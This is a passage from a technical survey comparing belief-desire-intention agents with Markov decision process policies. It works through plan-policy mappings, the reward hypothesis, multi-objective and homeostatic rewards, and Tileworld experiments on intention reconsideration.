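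Proposition 1 holds only if the "highest reward" in its condition on Del already allows for the time the plan will take, and that time isn't available to Del until M has made the plan. Suppose the robot is in C, where it can tidy the room for a reward of 6 or fetch a parcel from A and put it down in D for a reward of 10. The delivery takes seven actions, so with a discount of 0.9 per step it is worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.3, and an optimal policy tidies first. If Del compares only the undiscounted rewards, the robot sets off for A, and its plan disobeys the policy.

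This is also how Simari and Parsons explain why BDI agents struggle to behave optimally. In the classic design, the agent chooses its goal before considering the cost and likelihood of reaching it. For Proposition 2 to apply, Del would have to choose the best goal without that information. An agent whose intentions obeyed an optimal policy would behave optimally, so they do not conclude that the BDI model is inherently suboptimal. But in practice, designers build intentions from their knowledge of the domain, and the agent loses utility wherever that knowledge and the optimal policy differ.

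The two agents must also measure value in the same way. Simari and Parsons offer this formula as one way to score a plan:

V(ψ) = Σᵢ R(sᵢ₋₁, ψᵢ) / i

The formula divides the reward at step i by i, so earlier rewards count for more. A reward of 1 at step 1 scores 1 and a reward of 3 at step 4 scores 0.75, so the agent prefers the small early reward. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.19, so the agent prefers it instead. A BDI agent that used the formula could therefore correctly pick its best plan and still deviate from the optimal policy of an MDP agent that used the discount.

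Changing the discount would not remove the conflict in general. If both rewards are six steps further away, dividing by the step number gives 1/7, or 0.14, for the small one and 3/10, or 0.30, for the large one. The agent now prefers the large reward, but it will switch to the small one as the two get closer. With a constant discount, the agent's preference never depends on how far away the pair is. The two measures agree in the simplest case Simari and Parsons mention, where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. A plan with p actions then scores 1/p or 0.9ᵖ⁻¹, so the shortest plan scores highest either way. They present the formula only as an example, but their general conditions on plan values (no action has a negative cost, and the values depend on the rewards of the states the agent plans to visit) are too loose to guarantee that the measures agree.

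Proposition 2 has a similar weakness, because an i-plan is a fixed sequence with no provision for failure. Suppose the door between C and D sticks half the time, a detour to D takes three moves but always works, and arriving in D is worth 10. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that can keep trying the door expects about 9.1, against 8.1 for the detour, so the optimal policy is to try the door. But a BDI agent that counts nothing after a failure would value a plan with one attempt at the door at only 5, and would take the detour. The proposition therefore requires an agent that includes in a plan's value what it will do if the plan goes wrong, and those instructions are most of what a policy provides.

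Proposition 3 requires the agent's belief store to hold a probability distribution. Rao and Georgeff's practical interpreter could not meet this requirement because it limits beliefs to plain facts about the present.

### From a policy to plans

The procedure for extracting a plan from a policy is a simple search. Simari and Parsons call it policyToIplan:

1. Start from the agent's current state.
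2. Follow the policy, assuming that each action has its most likely outcome, until the value of the state stops rising.
3. Treat the state at this peak as the intention, and the actions that led to it as the i-plan.

The agent gets more plans by continuing to follow the policy from there. Without the assumption in step 2, the search would produce a branching tree instead of a single path. The procedure works on any policy, but because the plans follow that policy, they are only as good as it is.

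In the simplified office problem, where a robot carries one parcel for D, the values of A, B, C and D are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. From A, the search moves right three times and stops in D. The extracted intention is therefore to be in D with the parcel on board, and the plan ends just before the robot puts the parcel down. The search stops there because a state's value includes only rewards still to come, so the value falls to 0 once the robot has delivered the parcel and collected the 10. A designer who wanted "the parcel is in D" as the intention would have to include the rewarded action in the plan.

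Simari and Parsons acknowledge that nobody needs this procedure to run a robot, because an agent with an optimal policy can just execute it. The procedure might be more useful for explaining a policy to people, since "going to D" is easier to understand than a list of 22,848 states and actions.

### Plans that depend on what the agent observes

A fixed sequence of actions works poorly in a partially observable problem because the best next action often depends on what the agent has just observed. In *Constructing BDI Plans from Optimal POMDP Policies, with an Application to AgentSpeak Programming*, Pereira, Gonçalves and colleagues therefore extract rules instead of sequences.

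They first use the existing Witness algorithm to compute a policy graph. Each node contains an action, and each arrow from it corresponds to an observation the agent might make afterwards. Their own algorithm, policyToBDIplan, then turns each node into one AgentSpeak rule that performs the action, plus one rule per observation that posts the next node as a new goal.

Their example is the tiger problem, a standard test case. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the right door (in the sense of the correct one) earns 10, and opening the tiger's door costs 100. The agent can also listen, which costs 1 and indicates the correct side 85 per cent of the time. The policy has five nodes:

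| Node | Action | Next node if the tiger sounds right | Next node if the tiger sounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | listen | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | listen | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | open left door | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | listen | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | open right door | 0 | 0 |

The agent opens a door only after hearing the tiger twice in a row on the other side. If the two sounds disagree, it goes back to node 0 and starts again. (The printed policy table has the left door in node 4 as well, but the generated rules open the right one.)

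Pereira and colleagues ran the agent 100 times and report that it chose the correct door in 79.5 per cent of cases, "as expected" given that each sound is 85 per cent accurate. That figure cannot be right for this policy. Two sounds agree on the correct side with probability 0.85², or 0.7225, and on the wrong side with probability 0.15², or 0.0225, so when they agree they are correct about 97 per cent of the time. The reported accuracy is lower than that of acting on a single sound. At 79.5 per cent accuracy, opening doors would lose about 12.6 points per door on average, whereas at 97 per cent it would gain about 6.7. The translation looks correct, because the rules reproduce the graph node by node, so the fault is more likely in the test or in how they counted.

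The resulting program is a BDI agent mainly in its notation. Its goals are event goals in the strictest sense. They have names like State(3), which refer to nodes of the policy graph rather than to anything the agent wants to bring about, so a reader could not tell from them that the agent is trying to avoid a tiger. Pereira and colleagues describe the agent in this example as purely reactive, with no advantage from the BDI design.

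### From plans to a policy

The opposite translation, from plans to a policy, has more practical appeal. If a problem is too large to solve as an MDP, a designer may still know some good plans, and those plans could supply a policy that is usable though not optimal.

Simari and Parsons do this by numbering the steps of the plan. For an i-plan with utility U(ψ), they set

val(sᵢ₋₁, ψᵢ) = i · U(ψ)

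and give every other combination of state and action a value of 0. For the robot's path from A to D, with a utility of 1, moving right is worth 1 in A, 2 in B and 3 in C. The policy is to take the action with the highest value in each room, so the robot moves right three times, as the plan requires.

Their own worked example assigns the numbers to states instead of actions. For a two-action plan from S18 through S15 to the goal, S25, it gives those states the values 1, 2 and 3. A designer who numbered the office rooms this way would have to give D a 4. If D had no value, a robot in C that compared the neighbouring rooms would turn back towards B.

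What these numbers mean is less clear than how to assign them. The paper describes them as a reward function that marks the path, but they do not work as ordinary rewards, which an agent can collect again each time it repeats an action. Suppose D ends the task, the discount is 0.9, and the robot is in C. Moving right earns 3 and nothing more. Moving back to B earns 0, and returning to C earns 2. If V is the value of shuttling between the two rooms forever, then

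V = 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × V,

so V is 1.8/0.19, or about 9.47. The optimal policy for these rewards is never to finish.

The pseudocode can also be read as using the numbers as starting values for value iteration. But value iteration converges to the same values whatever it starts from, so the sweeps would eventually erase the plan if they could overwrite those numbers.

If the robot can collect each reward only once, it stops shuttling. From A, it collects 1, 2 and 3 in order, for a discounted total of 5.23, and no other route does better. But the state then has to record which rewards the robot has collected, and the method still fails when the robot doesn't start at the beginning of the plan. A robot that starts in C with nothing collected does best by going back to A and following the path from there, which is worth 4.24, compared with 3 for finishing at once.

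The numbers are best interpreted as fixed values that value iteration may not change. The sweeps then fill in values only for states off the path. If a storeroom opens off B, for instance, its value after one sweep is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and a robot that strays into it returns to B. Simari and Parsons point out that the designer can stop after any number of sweeps and have a usable policy, because the plan supplies sensible values from the start. After only a few sweeps, a robot that strays will take the shortest way back to the path, even if a better route to the goal exists. Further sweeps make it less likely to miss the better route.

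Reinforcement learning can reward progress repeatedly without encouraging loops. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that a designer can add rewards to an MDP without changing which policies are optimal, provided that the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount and Φ assigns each state a "potential". Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 1, 2 and 3 in A, B and C, and 0 once the task is over. Moving from C back to B then adds −1.2, and returning adds 0.7. Starting from C, the discounted added rewards total −3 whether the agent shuttles between C and B forever or finishes at once, so the choice between them depends only on the original reward for the delivery.

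Grzes and Kudenko, in *Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning*, derive such extra rewards from a plan written in STRIPS, a standard planning notation, and report that this outperformed other reinforcement-learning techniques. Their plan only guides the learner towards an optimal policy, which may depart from the plan, whereas Simari and Parsons want a policy that keeps to the i-plan even if that plan is poor.

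### Several plans in one policy

For an agent with more than one i-plan, the algorithm iplanToPolicy orders the plans by utility and numbers their actions consecutively across plans, so if the first plan has three actions, the second starts at 4. Proposition 4 states that the resulting policy conforms to the whole set of plans.

This cannot hold when two plans require different actions in the same state. Suppose the robot has a plan to go from A to D for a delivery and another to go from D back to A to charge, each with a utility of 1, and the state records only the room. The algorithm assigns these values:

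| Room | Moving right (delivery plan) | Moving left (charging plan) | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | – | right |
| B | 2 | 6 | left |
| C | 3 | 5 | left |
| D | – | 4 | left |

A robot that starts in A moves right to B, then left to A, then right again, and never delivers anything. The proof of Proposition 4 relies on the values rising from each step to the next, but that does not prevent this loop if a later plan assigns a higher value than an earlier one in a room they share.

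The designer can fix this by adding to the state whether the robot has delivered the parcel, so that the two plans no longer share any states. A BDI agent doesn't need this addition, because its current intention already records which errand it is on.

Simari and Parsons do discuss a related problem, caused by changes of intention. A policy built from the agent's current plans is a "snapshot" that may stop being valid when the agent reconsiders. To capture the agent's full behaviour, they propose running its deliberation and planning in every possible state and recording the action it would take there. If a plan already passes through a state, they reuse the plan's action. This method needs no rewards. They concede that it would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly, so its interest is theoretical. Their later book, *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention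 Model* (2011), also presents the mappings as a theoretical analysis.

Recording one action per state also assumes that the agent's choice depends only on the state of the world, but a committed agent's choice also depends on its intention. Suppose the robot is in B with 45 units of charge and a parcel for D. With the motivation strengths used earlier, energy outranks delivery by 55 to 50. A robot that deliberates afresh goes left to the charger, but one that has already committed to the delivery and doesn't reconsider goes right. The room, battery and parcel are the same in both cases, so a policy can reproduce both robots only if its states include the intention.

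### Translating a whole program

*Quantitative Verification and Strategy Synthesis for BDI Agents*, by Archibald, Calder and colleagues, includes the intentions by translating an entire BDI language, CAN, into an MDP. Each state consists of the agent's pending events, its beliefs and its partly executed plans. Most of the MDP's actions are decisions inside the agent, such as which event to take up, which plan to use for it and which intention to advance next. Physical actions can have several outcomes with given probabilities. The programmer leaves the internal decisions open, and a program called a model checker finds the best and worst ways to make them.

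In one example, a robot has to wrap two products before they spoil and then move them into storage. Wrapping and moving each fail 10 per cent of the time with expensive wrapping and 30 per cent of the time with cheap wrapping. The best strategy is to wrap the more urgent product first, then the other, and then move them, using expensive wrapping for both. It succeeds with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.6561. Using cheap wrapping for one product lowers the probability to 0.3969, and the deadlines rule out cheap wrapping for both. With the same plans but the worst decisions, the robot never stores both products.

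Their other example is a rover that must do experiments at two sites. If it makes its internal decisions badly, it drives to one site, switches to the other task before doing the experiment, drives to the other site, and switches back before doing the experiment there. CAN discards a plan once it has failed, so the rover eventually has no plans left for moving. The best strategy is certain to complete the mission, but the first such strategy the model checker found included needless trips. When Archibald and colleagues also asked for the least travel, it produced the obvious strategy of finishing at one site before going to the other.

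*LISA* is a simpler BDI architecture designed for this kind of checking. *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning* (2016) proves that LISA can also be abstracted as a Markov model, which can include the environment as well as the agent's reasoning. While running, the agent can also use the model to predict the outcomes of different strategies and choose between them.

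These translations preserve more of the BDI agent than a table of rooms and moves does, but their state spaces are larger. Simari and Parsons suggest using plans to make the MDP smaller instead. A typical BDI plan specifies which rooms to pass through but not every position inside them, so it groups together states that are equivalent for the current intention. An MDP solver could then work on the groups and, separately, on the details within each group. For a delivery, the office robot could ignore which rooms are tidy. This would reduce its 22,848 states to 1,428, but its policy could no longer take account of a chance to tidy a room on the way. In 2006 this proposal had not been demonstrated in practice. Experiments are needed to determine which approach performs better under limited computing time, because this can't be worked out from the mappings.

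### The same behaviour for different reasons

Simari and Parsons set rewards and desires aside at the start, so their results concern what the two agents do, not why. A robot may go to D because a clerk there needs a parcel or because someone has moved the charger there. If both reasons lead to the same moves, the i-plans are identical, and so are the parts of any policy that they obey.

The agent's reasons cannot be recovered from the policy either. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and so does adding differences in potential between states. Many reward functions therefore fit the same behaviour, and there may be no reward function that expresses everything several motivations do.

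Rewards that come from a plan are even more misleading. The moves on the path from A to D have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and the move out of C has the highest reward only because it is the last step. Someone who read these rewards as motivations would conclude that the robot cares three times as much about leaving C as about leaving A. If the clerk moved from D to A, a robot that wanted the clerk to have the parcel could make a new plan, but a robot following the rewards would still go to D.

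More recent work looks for intentions in behaviour without claiming to find the original reasons. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines evidence of intentional behaviour for a policy in an MDP that labels states of interest, such as "goal" or "collision", but has no reward function. In *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues let an observer propose the desires. A desire consists of a set of states and an action to perform in them, such as putting a parcel down when the robot is in D. They use records of the agent's behaviour to estimate the probability that it will fulfil the desire from its present state, and call this probability the strength of its intention.

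Suppose a robot is carrying a parcel to D. From B, it reaches C 90 per cent of the time and otherwise abandons the delivery. From C, it delivers the parcel 80 per cent of the time. The intention to deliver then has a strength of 0.8 in C and 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8) in B. The observer sets a commitment threshold, below which the intention doesn't count. With a threshold of 0.75, the robot counts as intending to deliver in C but not in B. A lower threshold explains more of the robot's behaviour but also produces more wrong explanations.

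Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this on agents that play Overcooked, a game where two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They proposed three desires: to start a soup, add onions to it and serve it. In a kitchen that kept the two cooks apart, one trained agent often acted on the first two desires but never served any soup. Another agent in the same kitchen never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the three, so the proposed desires explained none of its behaviour.

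## Can one reward function say what several motivations say?

Simari and Parsons compared plans with policies but left out desires and rewards. In an MDP, the reward function serves the same purpose as motivations, because it determines which outcomes the agent should prefer. The office robot may have separate motivations for energy, delivery and tidiness, but an MDP gives it only one numerical reward per step.

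Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn policies from rewards, have long argued about whether a single number can express all of an agent's goals. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single received number. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a related view in 2021. They write that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives", trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, a claim that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. They prefer one general method to methods for several objectives, which they regard as solutions to special cases.

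A single reward also has a practical advantage. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest experience, suit dynamic programming methods such as value iteration. A designer who can write such a reward can therefore use many existing algorithms.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) separates the task a designer has in mind from the reward meant to make an agent do it. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if each policy in the set scores higher than every policy outside it. The paper proves that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

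One of its simplest examples is an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Suppose the office rooms form a ring, and the robot may patrol clockwise or anticlockwise but must never turn back. If both patrols are optimal, both moves are optimal in every room, so a robot that goes clockwise in one room and anticlockwise in the next is also optimal.

The problem remains even if one patrol is allowed to score slightly less than the other. If the anticlockwise patrol scores less, there is some room where switching to clockwise would raise its score. A robot that switches only in that room shuttles back and forth, yet it scores at least as well as the anticlockwise patrol.

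Such cases are common. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that some sets were inexpressible under almost all the conditions they tried. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. Even when a suitable reward exists, it may not transfer to another environment. For example, a task may be expressible in each of two buildings, but only by using a different reward in each.

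The designer can easily fix the ring patrol by adding the robot's last direction to the state. Each reversal can then earn a reward of −1, and that reward is Markov in the enlarged state.

### When the hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over histories, which record what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories. They prove that a Markov reward can represent such preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

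- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin flip between A and C is better than the same flip between B and C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor between 0 and 1.

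The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility for each whole history. The fifth allows the designer to break that utility into steps:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, and the discount γ may vary from step to step. Without the fifth axiom, a designer can still define each reward as the change in utility at that step, but the reward may then depend on everything that happened before.

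The ring patrol violates the fifth axiom. Moving clockwise is better than moving anticlockwise if the previous move was clockwise, but worse if it was anticlockwise, so an earlier step reverses the preference between later ones. Beaudoin and Sloman's objections to a single scale for motives instead amount to denying completeness and transitivity.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) examines preferences that violate continuity because one outcome is so bad that any chance of it is worse than any safe alternative. The office robot's penalty of 100 for stranding itself can't express this. If we ignore later rewards, the robot will accept up to a 10 per cent risk of stranding for a delivery worth 10. A bigger penalty lowers the acceptable risk, but not to zero.

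Shakerinava and colleagues show that such preferences need a reward with two numbers, which the agent compares in order. The robot would first minimise the risk of stranding and consider deliveries only to break ties. This ordering is stricter than many designers would want, since the robot would give up any number of deliveries for a tiny reduction in risk.

### Two motivations and three outcomes

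Suppose the robot's shift can end in three ways, with delivery and tidiness scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) or (4, 4). The designer might take a weighted sum of the scores, or judge each outcome by the lower of its two scores.

| Outcome | Equal weights | Weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Worse-off motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| (0, 10) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No weighted sum chooses (4, 4) if neither weight is negative. With weights w and 1 − w, the outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the first two outcomes always scores 5 or more. The rule that maximises the lower of the two motivations' values chooses (4, 4).

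In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Suppose a rule ranks policies by combining several rewards. If a single Markov reward over the same states ranks all policies the same way, then so does some weighted sum of the original rewards. They require the whole ranking to match because an agent in a complicated environment will probably not find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the others correctly. A designer who cares only about the best outcome could assign a reward of 1 to (4, 4) and 0 to the rest, but would first have to work out that (4, 4) was the best outcome.

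The worse-off rule is also ambiguous when chance is involved. A robot that flips a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gets (5, 5) on average. If the designer applies the rule to this average, the coin flip scores 5 and ranks above (4, 4). If the designer applies it to each shift, the flip scores 0 every time and (4, 4) ranks higher. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, distinguish these methods as the utility of the average outcome and the average utility of the outcomes. They consider the first suitable for a process that runs many times, such as a company's video processing, and the second for a patient who will have a treatment only once.

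The two versions violate different axioms. The rule breaks independence when it is applied to averages, because (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally good but a coin flip between them is better than either. A richer state can't fix this, since the expected reward of a coin flip is the average of the rewards for its two results and can't exceed both. When the rule is applied to each shift, it is an ordinary utility function over whole histories, so it can break only the fifth axiom, and extra memory can repair that.

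### Adding running totals to the state

*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) gives a small example of how adding past rewards to the state helps. An agent first receives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) by chance and arrives in the same state either way. It then chooses between another (4, 0) and another (0, 4). An agent that observes only its current state chooses wrongly half the time and averages 2 for the worse-off objective. If the state also includes the totals so far, the agent can always choose the objective with the lower total, and the worse-off objective gets 4 every time.

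For the office robot, the designer can put both running totals in the state, give no reward during the shift, and give the smaller total as the reward at the end. This is an ordinary Markov reward in the enlarged state, and it makes (4, 4) worth 4 and the lopsided outcomes worth 0.

Including the totals in the state makes the table much larger. If the two totals each run from 0 to 10, they have 11 × 11 = 121 combinations, and the robot's 22,848 states become 2,764,608. A third motivation would raise the number to 30,410,688. A robot with a fixed finishing time also has to track how many steps remain.

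The designer can reduce the number of states by rewarding the robot whenever the smaller total rises. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the same amount, and they depend only on the difference between the totals. The difference has 21 possible values, from −10 to 10, so 479,808 states are enough.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general method for finding a small memory. The method merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, are equally good whatever plan follows, and stay equivalent after any shared next step. It keeps totals of (3, 1) and (5, 3) separate because the second pair is better by 2, even though the same choices are best after either. In the worst case, no histories merge and the memory grows with every step.

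Besides requiring a bigger table, combining the totals can make a good policy hard to compute. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Tian and Peng, 2022) studies a rule that maximises the expected geometric mean of the totals. It proves that finding even an approximately best policy is computationally intractable, including when the environment is small enough to write out as a table.

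Vamplew and Foale point out a practical drawback too. An agent with an ordinary reward can stop receiving it once training is over, but an agent that relies on running totals of its rewards must keep receiving them to update the totals. For example, a robot trained with motion-capture cameras would still need the cameras after training.

A learned model can estimate the missing rewards, but in Vamplew and Foale's example it would record the average, (2, 2), after the first step, and the agent would again have to guess. If a safe alternative always gave (3, 3), the agent should take it, although with the true running totals it should take the gamble and score 4. They therefore recommend training the agent with the estimates it will have later.

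### Motivations that change

The same method works for motivations that change during a run. Some changes need no extra memory. For example, the energy motivation used earlier (100 minus the battery level) changes all day, but the state already includes the battery level.

Other changes do require adding information to the state. Suppose a delivery is usually worth 10 but is worth 20 on days that the clerks declare urgent. The same delivery in the same state now has two values, and no function R(s, a) can return both. Adding "urgent" or "normal" to the state solves this and doubles the number of states to 45,696. Likewise, if the robot's desire to tidy grew while the rooms went untidied, the state would have to include the current level of that desire.

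A robot that could declare days urgent would have a reason to declare every day urgent, because an MDP counts each reward at the value in force when it arrives. If the robot judged the declaration by its present motivations, under which a delivery is worth 10, it would expect no gain. The designer therefore has to prevent the robot from declaring days urgent or change how the reward counts.

### Rewards from bodily needs

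Designers usually choose rewards by hand. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive them from an animal's needs instead. Each bodily variable hᵢ, such as temperature or glucose, has an ideal level hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the body H, the list of these variables, is from its ideal levels, and the reward is the reduction in drive:

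D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)

With the constants n = 4 and m = 2, a single need has a drive equal to the square of its deviation. If we measure the office robot's deviation from a full battery in tens of units, filling the battery from 80 gives a reward of 2² = 4, and filling it from 20 gives 8² = 64. The robot performs the same action in the same room both times, so a reward function that took only the room as its state couldn't give both values. The state must also include the battery level or the drive calculated from it. Keramati and Gutkin's agents therefore learn over internal and external states together.

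When an agent has several needs, the reward for meeting one depends on the levels of the others. If a second need is 3 units from its ideal level, filling the battery from 80 lowers the total drive from √(2⁴ + 3⁴) ≈ 9.85 to 9, so the reward is only 0.85. Keramati and Gutkin use this interaction to explain why hunger suppresses other motivated behaviour. The example also shows that one reward function can combine needs in a way that no weighted sum of separate drives could, as long as the state includes the current level of each need.

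Discounting turns out to be essential in this theory. Without it, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A robot that starts and finishes with a full battery earns nothing overall, whether its battery stayed above 80 or fell to 5 on the way. With a discount γ below 1, the sum becomes

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

so maximising reward is the same as minimising discounted drive. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount future rewards. The argument depends on defining reward as a reduction, however. A designer who simply charged the robot for its current drive at every step would give it a reason to stay charged throughout a shift even without discounting.

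The theory also accounts for anticipation. In an earlier experiment, animals received a cue and then an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop faded over eight days, and when the animals received the cue without ethanol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learned to start warming itself at the cue. The maintenance goals described earlier needed a forecast from elsewhere in the agent, whereas this agent learned from experience which action would prevent a deviation. Because the simulation had adjustable parameters, it shows that the theory can reproduce the pattern, which is weaker evidence than predicting it in advance.

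### What behaviour reveals about rewards

Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and they can represent different motives. In the simplified problem with one parcel for D, suppose one robot earns 10 for putting the parcel down at D. A second robot earns nothing for the delivery but loses 1 at every step until the task ends. Both move right until they reach D and put the parcel down.

A new situation can reveal the difference between the two rewards. If someone installs a button in A that ends the task at once, a robot starting in A with the first reward ignores it, because the delivery is worth 7.29 from there. The second robot presses the button because it loses only 1 by doing so, compared with about 3.44 on the way to D. But no such test would reveal whether the first robot's delivery was worth 10 or 1,000 if all its other rewards were scaled up to match.

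Any behaviour maximises some reward function, as long as the agent always does the same thing in the same state. The observer can assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else, so even a robot that spins in circles counts as maximising reward. Skalse and Abate regard the hypothesis as trivial when it asks only for a reward that makes a given policy optimal, which is another reason they ask for the whole ranking.

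Bowling and colleagues' theorem determines the reward, except for its scale, if we know the agent's preferences between all lotteries over histories. Behaviour shows much less, because the agent acts only in the situations it meets. Abel and Ho compare rewards to expressions in a language, where each expression's meaning is a preference. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different numbers can express the same preference, just as different sentences can describe the same event.

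### A richer state or several objectives?

Defenders of a single reward can answer many counterexamples by adding information to the state. For an agent that wants to avoid variable returns, Bowling and colleagues add what it has already earned. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) accept that having several drives, or drives whose weights change, doesn't defeat the reward hypothesis. They object that many biological needs are limits to stay within, not quantities to maximise.

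Suppose the office robot may run at most a 5 per cent risk of stranding per shift. A risky route gives 10 deliveries with a 10 per cent risk, and a safe one gives 4 deliveries with none. Choosing between them by coin flip meets the limit and averages 7 deliveries, so it is better than always taking the safe route. As with the earlier coin flip, no reward function can give this one a higher expected reward than both routes. Bowling and colleagues agree that such limits can violate independence and continuity. A designer with a fixed limit on risk may well want the robot to decide by coin flip whether to risk stranding, though a defender of the axioms might object that it shouldn't.

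Skalse and Abate raise a different problem with instructions such as "always be able to return to the start". If a designer knows a building's layout, they can list the rooms with no way back and penalise the agent for entering them. No single reward does this for every building, because the list depends on the layout.

Other critics worry more that people can't tell from a single reward what the agent did. If the office robot reports a reward of 4 under the worse-off rule, its designer can't tell whether the shift ended at (4, 4) or (4, 30). In the second case, the robot may have neglected deliveries while tidying rooms that were already acceptable. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for planning with explicit goals and constraints instead of a reward function, partly because maximising reward destroys interpretability.

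Enlarging the state overcomes the objection about expressive power in some cases, but the critics are still partly right. To follow the worse-off rule, the robot has to track how each motivation is doing, or at least the difference between them, so the single reward replaces only the final comparison. If the state includes both totals, the designer can read them at any time. Keeping only the difference requires fewer states, but then the designer can see that tidiness is 26 points ahead without knowing whether deliveries stand at 4 or at 40.

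## Which approach performs better when computing time is limited, and can the two be joined?

Adding running totals to the state lets an MDP express more but makes it harder to solve, so computing time matters when a designer chooses between a policy and a BDI agent. The most direct comparison of the two used a simulated world called Tileworld.

### Tileworld

Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette described this world in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). An agent moves around a grid containing tiles, holes and obstacles, and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear at random, so a plan can become useless before the agent finishes it. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way to control an agent's reasoning to depend largely on the agent's world, so they made both the agent and the world adjustable.

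Later experiments used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole. It can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and knows where the holes are without spending time to find out. It plans a route to only one hole at a time.

*Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) used a grid of 20 × 20 cells. Each hole was worth 10 points and lasted 240 to 960 steps of the world, and a new one appeared every 60 to 240 steps, so there were about four holes on the grid at a time. The world's "dynamism", which ranged from 1 to 80, was the number of steps the world took for each step of the agent. At a dynamism of 1, every hole lasted at least 240 agent steps, and the agent could cross the grid in 19. At 80, a hole lasted only 3 to 12 agent steps, so many disappeared before the agent could reach them.

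The main measure is effectiveness, which is the agent's score divided by the highest score it could in principle have achieved.

### Bold, cautious and adaptive agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared two ways of handling intentions in Tileworld. A bold agent finishes its current plan before it deliberates again, while a cautious agent reconsiders after every action. *On the Problem of Comparing Two Models for Rational Decision Making* (Parsons and Simari, 2003) summarises the results. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did well, while cautious ones wasted time reconsidering. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when a hole had disappeared and could take advantage of new ones.

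Planning time also matters. If planning takes four time steps, a bold agent reaches a hole nine cells away in 13 steps, while a cautious agent needs 45 because it plans before every move.

Schut and Wooldridge repeated the comparison and added an adaptive agent, which decides for itself when to reconsider. They adapted an idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as another action with a value:

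value of deliberating = expected benefit − cost of the time it takes

The benefit of deliberating is how much better the agent's next action will be than if it follows its current plan. The agent deliberates when the value of doing so is positive.

Computing this value exactly would itself take too long, so the Tileworld agent uses a rough estimate. It keeps to its plan as long as

d < D / n

where d is the distance to the hole it is heading for, D is the average distance to all the cells on the grid, and n is an estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated.

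Suppose D is 10 and the agent is 6 moves from its hole. If one new hole has probably appeared, the agent carries on because 10/1 is more than 6, but if two have, it reconsiders because 10/2 is less than 6. When it is only 2 moves away, it reconsiders only if five new holes have probably appeared. The agent becomes harder to distract as it gets closer to its goal. A rule like this could have helped the office robot whose energy motivation took over just as it was about to put a parcel down. However, the estimate doesn't include the chance that the agent's own hole has disappeared.

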